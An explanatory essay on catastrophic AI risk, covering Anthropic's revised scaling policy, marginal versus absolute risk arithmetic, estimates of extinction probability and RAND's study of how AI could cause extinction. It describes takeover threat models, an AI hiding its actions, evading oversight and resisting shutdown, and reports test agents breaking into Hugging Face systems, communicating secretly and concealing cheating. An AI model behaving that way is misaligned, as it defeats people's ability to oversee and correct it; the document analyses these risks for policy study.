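Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, instead separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever others do from those the whole industry would need to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic recommends the industry-wide measures but does not promise to take them alone.

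Anthropic's main argument is that total risk depends on every developer. If careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, another reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone, although it had always been free to revise the policy.

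Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, contains three commitments about competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, broadly those that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no rival soon will, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
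- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary.
- If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay.

These commitments do not cover a close race against a careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous situation. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments do not cover.

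The rewrite makes arguments from marginal risk easier to see. If Anthropic judges that the industry's absolute risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must report publicly how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The rules don't limit how much total risk the company can justify with this argument.

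Other developers have changed less. In September 2025 Google DeepMind deleted a sentence saying that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it kept the comparison of security levels. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks up to the summer of 2026. It contains only two versions of OpenAI's, so the April 2025 clause was apparently still in place at that point.

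### Small steps that add up

Suppose that a certain kind of misuse carries a yearly disaster risk of 1 in 1,000, and that a rule lets each new model raise the risk by up to 5% over the level just before its release. If twenty releases in a row use the full allowance, the risk becomes

1.05²⁰ = 2.65

times what it was, or 2.65 in 1,000. Every release has passed. With the same 5% allowance measured from the original level, the second release would have failed, because two steps of 5% make 10.25%. Even a much looser fixed limit, set at double the original risk, would have stopped the fifteenth.

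The rule is also easy to get around. A single model that raised the risk by 20% would fail, but four releases that each raised it by 4.7% would pass and together raise the risk by about the same amount. One company releasing two models a year would take ten years to reach 2.65 times the original risk, while ten such companies would reach it in one. A yearly limit on each company's increase would stop it from splitting one large step into several, but only a limit shared by all the companies would stop the risk from rising faster as their number grows.

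The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all six companies belong, calls this danger "risk creep". It suggests that developers might commit to standards as strict as the industry's current ones and share enough information for others to check. That would prevent a company from falling behind its peers, but the commitment would weaken if standards fell across the whole industry.

The Forum also objects, fairly, that fixed baselines don't account for threats changing for reasons unrelated to AI. If a new laboratory technique made an attack easier for everyone, a limit fixed in 2023 might block a model that added no risk. The calculation above also leaves out any improvement in society's defences, which could offset part of the increase. But fixed baselines are workable for some purposes. Anthropic still defines its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons by comparison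 with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

Some evidence suggests that written standards are weakening. Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions of the frameworks and found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers' accounts of the revisions did not fully identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. These percentages may be inexact, because an AI system did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently. They also don't show that competition caused the changes. But people who want to detect gradual erosion need to see each change, which they often can't do.

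### Small shares of a large risk

Marginal risk can also be misleading when several companies act at once. Suppose that three developers are trying to build an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. Each has an independent 80% chance of succeeding, and each is equally likely to get there first. The first such system has a 10% chance of being safe, in which case it prevents any dangerous successor, but if it is unsafe, everyone dies.

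The chance that all three fail to build the system is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the chance of disaster is 99.2% × 90%, about 89.3%. The table repeats the calculation for fewer developers.

| Developers | Chance that someone builds the system | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| Two | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Three | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

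Any of the three developers can truthfully say that it adds only 2.9 points to the total risk of 89.3%, which would still be 86.4% without it. Together their marginal shares come to 8.6 points, less than a tenth of the risk that would disappear if all three stopped. No developer counts the rest, because if one stopped, the other two would probably cause the same disaster.

The gap between the total risk and the sum of the marginal shares is large because the individual risks are large. If three developers each carried an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total would be 2.97% and each marginal share 0.98 points, so the shares would add up to nearly the total. Marginal accounting therefore leaves out the most risk when the danger is greatest. Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any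 two would have caused the disease. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would have changed nothing, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

Although a share of 2.9 percentage points is small compared with the total, it amounts to about 230 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. A developer who believed these numbers could not dismiss its contribution as negligible under the expected-value reasoning set out earlier.

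The third developer could argue more convincingly that its presence makes the outcome safer. If it has more than about a 19% chance of making its system safe, against 10% for the others, its entry lowers the total risk below 86.4%. Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier resembles this one. But every developer can believe that it is the careful one, and the calculation assumes that a new competitor does not make the others hurry. If the third developer's chance of making its system safe is 30%, the total risk falls to 82.7%, but that gain disappears if the extra competition cuts its rivals' chance from 10% to about 4%.

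### Keeping the comparison and adding a ceiling

Marginal assessment has two strong advantages. Researchers can measure some of the marginal risk, as in the trials that compared volunteers with and without AI, whereas estimating absolute risk requires many quantities that nobody has measured. Marginal assessment also helps keep controls proportionate to the harm they prevent, because a safeguard that sends every attacker to a competitor's model prevents very little harm but still burdens honest users.

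Whether a company should add a safeguard can depend on whether its rival has one. The developer's hypothetical safeguard had to cut the yearly probability of disaster by 0.08 percentage points to justify its cost. Suppose that two companies offer equally dangerous models. If only one adds the safeguard, most attackers switch to the other model and the probability falls by 0.03 points. If both add it, the probability falls by 0.2 points. A company should therefore add the safeguard only if its rival already has it, because the first safeguard removes less than the required 0.08 points, while the second removes a further 0.17.

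The two companies can therefore settle into both adding the safeguard or both leaving it out, and each company's assessment would be correct in either case. It is better for both to add it, since 0.2 points exceeds the 0.16 needed to cover both companies' costs. A clause that lets a company relax when its rival is careless helps keep both without the safeguard. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals helps keep it in place at both companies, provided each can verify what the other is doing.

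A fixed ceiling on absolute risk would limit the damage when companies settle into the worse pattern. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, recommend that each developer state the greatest risk it will accept, called its risk tolerance, as a probability and a severity. A company might say that it will accept no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of contributing to an event that kills 1,000 people. If it later raised the figure, everyone could see the change. All twelve developers they assessed scored below 25% on defining such a tolerance, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

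The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* combines the two approaches. It sets fixed red lines for unacceptable outcomes, with yellow lines as early warnings, and weighs the benefits of openness against marginal risk at each stage. Because nobody can recall released weights, it also calls for more cautious triggers for open-weight models than for closed ones. A developer following it could compare its model with others to choose between safeguards, but not to justify crossing a red line.

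A ceiling on absolute risk requires someone to estimate that risk, a problem that marginal assessment avoids. When the middle half of forecasters' answers on biological risk covers a 200-fold range, a company can probably find a respectable estimate that keeps it under its limit. Separate ceilings for each company also don't cap the total risk. If ten companies each accept an independent 0.1% yearly chance of disaster, the combined chance is about 1% a year.

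Anthropic's older policy came close to setting a ceiling, though without a number, and the company dropped it largely because its rivals had no such limit. Anthropic now says the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. Those overseers would have to divide the permitted risk between established companies and newcomers and find a way to hold developers in other countries to the same limit.

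## Arguments for extinction that run through many steps

Setting a ceiling on total risk requires estimating it, and in September 2026 millions of people learned how high some AI researchers' estimates are. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed. According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

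Other prominent people had given similar figures for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI; up to 20% from Elon Musk; and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These figures are hard to compare. Amodei was estimating the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could fall well short of extinction. Hinton's range covers the next three decades, according to The Conversation. A 10% chance is about 0.35% a year if spread evenly over thirty years, but about 1% a year over ten.

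Neither Coxon nor Hubinger thinks that today's models could kill everyone. Hubinger called the risk from present models low and said he fears superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Coxon told CNN that current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree, IBTimes Australia reported in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Hubinger's 10% estimate depends on an argument about systems that nobody has built yet, so measurements of what existing chatbots add to existing harms are weak evidence for or against it.

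Sceptics reply that extinction would require every one of a long series of assumptions to be true. Three of the five experts whom The Conversation asked in October 2025 said that AI poses no existential risk. In an interview for *AI could possibly end humanity* (Broad and Metz, 2026), Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, said "We are very far away" and that he would worry more about a virus escaping from a laboratory. Philip Ball, writing in Prospect, objects more to the framing than to the numbers. He thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate, and he cites critics who regard extinction as a distraction from harms already happening. He may be right about the framing even if the 10% is correct, so the probability should be examined separately.

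### Six premises and their product

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) lists the steps of what he considers the core argument and gives each one a probability. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. Such a system would have a reason to seek power, because power helps with most goals. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a system seeking power would work against the people trying to stop it.

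Each percentage in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
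| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% is for existential catastrophe, which includes a future in which people survive under the permanent control of machines. Extinction would require at least one more step, which has its own physical obstacles.

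Premises 3 and 5 lower the product most. Premise 3 depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, and premise 5 on whether people regain control after the first serious damage. There is no historical frequency for either. Carlsmith calls his estimate "highly-unstable", and his low and high figures are 0.1% and 40%.

By May 2022 he had raised the estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the probabilities are enough to do this. If the first five rise to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the product is 10.4%, and it would be hard to show that 46% is a better guess than 40% for either of the two weakest premises. Treating the first two premises as settled by progress since 2021 gives roughly the same figure, because the other four multiply to 9.9%. That reasoning uses a lot of new evidence about what AI can do, but none about whether people can control it.

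The next table shows how much depends on the probability given to each step.

| Probability of every step | Six steps | Twelve steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 28% |
| 80% | 26% | 7% |
| 70% | 12% | 1.4% |
| 60% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

In a six-step argument, someone who gives each step a 90% chance ends up with a risk estimate 34 times as high as someone who gives each step 50%. The sceptics are right that every step must hold, but the number of steps alone doesn't make the conclusion improbable. Six steps at 68% each give a total probability of about 10%.

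### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, thinks that calculations of this kind tend to come out too low, a mistake he called the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was Nate Silver's estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. *The Multi Stage Fallacy and the 10 Lock Problem* (2016) recounts that Silver thought Trump had to pass six stages and had a 50% chance at each. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky objected to Silver's method; the win alone doesn't prove that the forecast was bad, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

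The rule for multiplying is exact:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

In a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky says that anyone estimating the probability of a later stage has to assume that every earlier stage has already happened. For example, a candidate who has survived five contests is probably stronger than he looked before the first, so his chance in the sixth should be well above 50%.

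Treating the steps as independent can cause a large error. Suppose that aligning advanced AI is either hard or easy, with equal probability, and that a disaster takes three steps. Each step has a 90% chance if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Judged separately, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. The true probability is half of 72.9% plus half of 0.1%, which is 36.5%. If the first step happens, alignment is probably hard, so the second step has an 82% chance. If both happen, the third has an 89% chance.

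A second problem is that small errors accumulate. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that people find middling probabilities reasonable, so someone can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into many steps and slightly underestimating the probability of each. If the right figure for each step is 90% and a cautious analyst writes 80%, the estimate for an event with six steps is 26% instead of 53%. With twelve steps, it is 7% instead of 28%.

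The number of steps in an argument is partly the author's choice. Carlsmith includes an understanding of power in his first premise, while *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats a system's awareness of its own situation as a separate claim. If people assigned each claim a probability of about 70%, an argument split into more claims would look weaker even if its content were the same.

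The calculation may also leave out other routes to the same disaster. Carlsmith deliberately examines one kind of danger and puts less emphasis than some writers on AI that rapidly improves itself, which is what Hubinger fears most. His figure also excludes existential catastrophes that people cause on purpose with AI. Even within the kind of danger he examines, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives described in premise 2. He has said he doubts such exceptions make up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, his 5% would become 10%.

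The first objection doesn't apply to Carlsmith's method, because he states each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. He may still have failed to imagine the worlds in which they hold fully, and it isn't obvious which way that would bias his estimates. If AI systems had already done $1 trillion of damage while seeking power, alarmed governments might shut them down, which lowers the probability of premise 5. But the systems would also have beaten the defences that people had prepared, which raises it. Anyone who invokes the fallacy still has to say which of his six probabilities is too low and why.

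### Vivid stories

The opposite error is to tell a convincing story without asking how likely its parts are. Broad and Metz, for example, compare AI with other dangers and present it as long-established science that one gallon of anthrax would be enough to kill everyone if it were spread in the right way. The hard part is distributing it to eight billion people, most of whom would by then be trying to avoid it, so the amount needed is almost no guide to the risk.

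Stories about AI can hide difficulties. In the worst scenario that Axios outlines, AI improves AI faster than people can understand and eventually produces systems too capable to control. "Eventually" could mean a month or a century, and during that time people might slow the process, learn to supervise it or find that it runs short of computing power. A story with more detail about each stage would be easier to picture but less probable, because every added detail is one more thing that has to happen.

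Some psychologists think people generally fail to multiply the probabilities of the steps in a chain. *The Multi Stage Fallacy and the 10 Lock Problem* is somewhat skeptical of that claim, since in real life passing one step often makes the next more likely. But when the steps are independent, ten steps that are each 90% likely have only a 35% chance of all happening.

Lists of alternative routes can mislead too. If someone lists ten independent ways AI could end civilisation and gives each a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 40%. If the right figure for each were 0.5%, the total would be under 5%. People are reluctant to give probabilities close to 0% or 100%, which pushes the answer up when they combine alternative routes and down when they multiply the steps of a single route. An author can therefore choose the format that suits their conclusion.

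Hubinger's post gave only an overall figure, without the steps behind it, which is natural on social media but makes the figure hard to argue with. Carlsmith's numbers may be no more accurate, but they are tied to separate premises, so a critic can accept premises 1 and 2 and reject premise 3. Both sides then know that they disagree about how hard alignment is.

### When the calculation may be wrong

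A long chain can produce a very small number. A sceptic who lists twenty steps and gives each 35% ends up with less than one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why no one should accept such a result at face value. An expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the expert's argument is sound, and the argument may contain a mistake. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

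P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and gives the catastrophe a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is about one in a billion. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

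A one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument is flawed is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that, if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get a drug dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though they know a patient's life may depend on it. The flaw may be in the background theory, in the model built from it or in the arithmetic. If each of these has a 99% chance of being right, given that the ones before it are, the whole argument has a 97% chance of being right.

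Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva, might create a black hole and destroy the earth. One physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That paper puts the chance of an error in the safety assessment at roughly one in 10 or one in 100. Because an error is so much more likely than 10⁻⁴⁰, the assessment can't support a figure anywhere near that low.

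If the collider's safety argument had a one-in-100 chance of being mistaken, the risk of the collider destroying the earth was roughly one in 100 at most. It would be that high only if a mistaken argument guaranteed disaster. If the chance of disaster given a mistake were one in a million, the total risk would be one in 100 million. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody is likely to have accurate values for these probabilities, though rough ones are enough to show that the original figure was too confident. They also note that a second, independent safety argument reduces the doubt, since both arguments would have to be wrong.

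If there is a 1% chance that the sceptic's list of twenty steps is badly conceived, and a 1% risk of disaster in that case, the resulting risk is one in 10,000, over 100,000 times the original answer. Climate economists have argued at length about the further problem of what to do about a small chance of an immense loss.

The correction matters much less for a moderate estimate, and can raise or lower it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Carlsmith's six premises are the wrong way to think about the danger. If the risk in that case is 1%, his 5% estimate falls to 4.2%. If it is 20%, the estimate rises to 8%. Neither change is large compared with his range of 0.1% to 40%.

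### Where the numbers come from

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also led the work on judging open models by their marginal risk, think governments should not use estimates of extinction risk from AI at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they ask how a forecaster could justify such an estimate to someone who doubts it. Insurers can use records of past accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones because physics connects the two, but no comparable theory connects today's AI to a loss of control. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

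In their view, a good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem, because it can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare events. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Under the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, each would have to answer about a trillion questions for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

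This argument is weaker against Hubinger than it first appears. If both forecasters answer the same questions, about 80,000 questions are enough to tell them apart, and if the second one never gives a probability below 10%, about 800 are enough. An active forecaster could answer 800 questions in a few years, so a habit of saying 10% about things that almost never happen would be detectable. But this doesn't affect Narayanan and Kapoor's other point, that someone who predicts elections well has not shown any skill at predicting what a superintelligence would do.

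They suspect that most estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and among those who work on safety, a high estimate can be a sign of commitment. Some commentators also suspected Hubinger of marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. There are also pressures to understate the risk. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press and express more fear in private. Nobody has measured either bias, so nobody can correct for them.

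AI researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In the best-known survey of them, conducted in 2023, 1,321 respondents gave a probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. A decision maker who weighted every respondent equally would use the mean, and so would act largely on that minority's opinion.

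The question set no deadline, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Hubinger's estimate for a decade or Carlsmith's for the period to 2070. Researchers who worry about extinction may also have been more willing to reply, a criticism of this series of surveys that Narayanan and Kapoor mention.

Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. He thinks their agreement is unlikely to reflect independent judgement. The models learned from text that includes published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. A reader who asks a chatbot for a second opinion may be getting the published estimates back.

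A forecasting tournament in 2022 gave people months to persuade one another and offered money to those who succeeded. The median AI expert ended with a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster ended at 0.38%, and three-quarters of the superforecasters were at 1% or below. Few people changed their minds. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

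Events since then have helped settle only part of this disagreement. Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test, which suggests giving more weight to people who expected fast progress when judging Carlsmith's first premise. That error is much weaker evidence about premises 3 and 5, on which AI experts have no record of successful forecasts either, so the eightfold gap between the two medians remains hard to interpret.

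### Deciding without an agreed number

Carlsmith sympathises with people who distrust any forecast decades ahead, but replies that "our actions will often express 'bets'" about the future even when nobody states a forecast. Under the break-even rule, the developer's hypothetical safeguard was worth its cost if it cut one in ten million from the yearly probability of a disaster that would kill everyone alive. A government that considers the safeguard and declines to require it is in effect betting that the cut would be smaller, even if no official has written down a number.

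The superforecasters' 0.38%, spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, is about one in 20,000 a year, or some 500 times the break-even figure. The safeguard would therefore be worthwhile if it removed one five-hundredth of the risk. On the experts' 3%, it would have to remove only about one part in 3,800. The two groups' dispute, which months of argument failed to settle, affects the decision only if the safeguard's effect lies between those two fractions. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and a safeguard that does nothing about superintelligence removes none of the risk that Hubinger describes.

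The bet is also less informative than it sounds. It reveals only whether a government puts the probability of extinction above or below a threshold, and only if the government is trying to maximise expected value. A government that follows minimax regret can choose without assigning any probability. Another may adopt a measure because it prevents enough fraud or hacking to cover its cost, in which case the decision doesn't show how likely the government thinks extinction is.

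Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest objection is about legitimacy. They argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and a leading researcher's belief that the probability of extinction is 10% does not give the public a reason it can check. But a government that permits something dangerous also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, so inaction needs justification too. A ministry could partly justify a measure by publishing its break-even figure, naming the step in the argument that the measure is meant to block, and giving any evidence that it would do so. For a rule about self-improving AI, that evidence might come from tests of whether developers can notice and stop a system that is trying to evade them. People can run these tests long before they agree on the probability of extinction.

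## RAND's study of whether AI could cause extinction

Extinction, which leaves no survivors, is a narrower outcome than the existential catastrophe to which Carlsmith gave a 5% chance. In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American.

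Vermeer and his two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove this. They examined only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, and set aside whether it would try.

One good example can refute a hypothesis like this, but no search can prove it, because there may be a scenario nobody thought of. The method also doesn't give a probability of extinction, but the team doubted that such forecasts help policymakers.

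### Three ways of killing nearly everyone

| Threat | What stands between mass death and extinction | RAND's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads are too few to hit everyone or contaminate all farmland | Probably not an extinction threat |
| Engineered disease | Some communities would isolate themselves | Plausible, if an AI could also reach those communities |
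| Deliberate climate change | People could move to places that stay habitable, such as the poles | Not with carbon dioxide, but possible with much stronger greenhouse gases |

RAND's conclusion about nuclear war concerns whether people would survive it, and doesn't rule out AI starting one. The researchers treat two routes to nuclear use as serious risks in the full study, according to *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on these dangers. An AI might deceive officials who can influence a launch, or take control of nuclear systems without authorisation. RAND also considered the soot that would darken the sky after a war, but judged that even an AI targeting the most flammable areas couldn't match the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

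The hardest part of causing extinction with disease would be killing the last few survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Reducing eight billion people to 4,000 would take a death rate of 99.99995%. RAND concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, but if one person in 10,000 avoided infection, 800,000 would still survive. *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* lists likely survivors, including submarine crews and remote peoples, though it makes an exception for a malevolent superintelligence that could hunt them down.

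The climate scenario requires a few hundred megatons of potent greenhouse gases that stay in the atmosphere for centuries. That is less than the mass of plastic people make each year, but an AI would have to arrange the production without international monitors stopping it.

Two critics writing in Breakthrough Journal find these scenarios inconsistent, asking why an AI that could secretly take over enough industry to heat the planet couldn't also make more warheads. RAND has a partial defence, because factories can already make the gases in bulk, while the material for warheads is scarce and closely guarded. But RAND still bases its nuclear conclusion on today's stockpile, while allowing an AI in the climate scenario to build up whatever it needs.

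RAND's researchers therefore found possible routes to extinction for two of their three threats. Vermeer's summary, that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, is consistent with that finding but sounds more reassuring.

### What an AI would need

The researchers concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
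- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people, because finishing off the survivors would take further action after society collapsed

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Current systems fall well short. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

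AI agents have shown early signs of concealment. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, then communicated secretly and covered up their cheating. But the critics in Breakthrough Journal point out that training had rewarded such tactics and that OpenAI had deliberately disabled its standard safeguards. The incident is some evidence about the third ability but no evidence that an AI would adopt extinction as a goal.

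That first requirement may be too strict. Vermeer says none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident, which is plausible for those scenarios. But Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a system could cause catastrophic harm without hostility, for example by pursuing a badly specified objective. They also insist that any argument for extinction must explain why people would fail to survive and adapt, and this applies to accidental extinction too.

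### Methods RAND did not consider

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND gave no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three known threats. The researchers were trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves. One reader replied that even a superintelligence would have a limited set of tools, and that the Observatory should have named a method RAND missed.

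The objection is weaker against RAND's findings about physical limits. Greater intelligence doesn't add warheads to the stockpile or shrink farmland, so these limits apply to any attacker using those weapons. But no list of known methods can put an upper limit on the total risk. The correction from *Probing the Improbable* applies here. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that RAND's list missed a workable method can't put the chance that a determined superintelligence succeeds much below 10%, if it has the other abilities that method requires. The 10% is a guess, and the Observatory admits that calculations can do little to settle the matter.

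Its other objection is that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone to take over. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population. Once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, including by ordering some people to kill others.

The Dutch example understates the force involved, because Germany had also invaded by land. The occupation ended when outside armies defeated Germany, and people ruled by a worldwide AI would have no such help. RAND argues that humanity is too dispersed to kill quickly, but dispersal would give little protection against a ruler with unlimited time. The Observatory still has to explain why an AI that had already taken control would want everyone dead. If it didn't want that, humanity would still have lost power permanently,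 which Carlsmith counts as an existential catastrophe and RAND's test leaves out.

### Checkpoints on the way to independence

RAND's fourth requirement, that AI be able to survive without people, is central to an argument by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They say one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that current AI does none of these to humans. They argue that AI depends on people for its energy, raw materials and chips, and that a superintelligence would presumably recognise this and try to preserve humanity.

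That would change only if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data-centre construction all ran without people. Richards and colleagues expect full automation to take a long time, and people to have a chance to intervene at each major step. Giving an AI autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction would be another point where people could intervene. They conclude that some research on extinction is worthwhile, but that it shouldn't be a global priority, because governments have limited attention and other harms are already happening.

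Critics accept that AI depends on people now but don't expect this to last. Companies and countries gain from automation, so they have reasons to hurry past the checkpoints. People also have to recognise the danger before they can intervene, and a system that hid its aims would look like a useful product at every stage. Dependence doesn't guarantee decent treatment, since an AI could keep people alive only as workers. It also offers no protection from a system that doesn't care about its own survival, or from people who use AI because they want everyone dead.

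Robots are the easiest part of this to check. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one participant says manufacturers make about 10,000 suitable robots a year and production is growing, so an AI clever enough to operate them might have many bodies to use. Another replies that today's humanoid robots are much worse than people at handling objects.

A separate RAND paper on robotics raises a problem for gradual checkpoints. Millions of robots might be one software update away from serving a hostile AI. Inspectors could watch the number of robots rise for years without seeing anything dangerous, and then an update could make the robots dangerous overnight. Limits on remote updates would have to come while the robots still seemed harmless.

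Richards and colleagues also give an example that counts against RAND's first requirement. In the Late Devonian period, spreading plants changed the atmosphere, which scientists believe helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species. They use this to show that superior intelligence doesn't decide which species survive, but it also shows that extinction doesn't require an objective. Unlike Devonian animals, people could notice such a change and respond, provided they still controlled the machines causing it.

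### Why a pandemic would probably leave survivors

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed case that extinction by biological means is much harder to cause than a biological catastrophe. His *Exaggerating the risks* (2023) challenges Toby Ord's estimate of a 1-in-30 chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Ord co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*.

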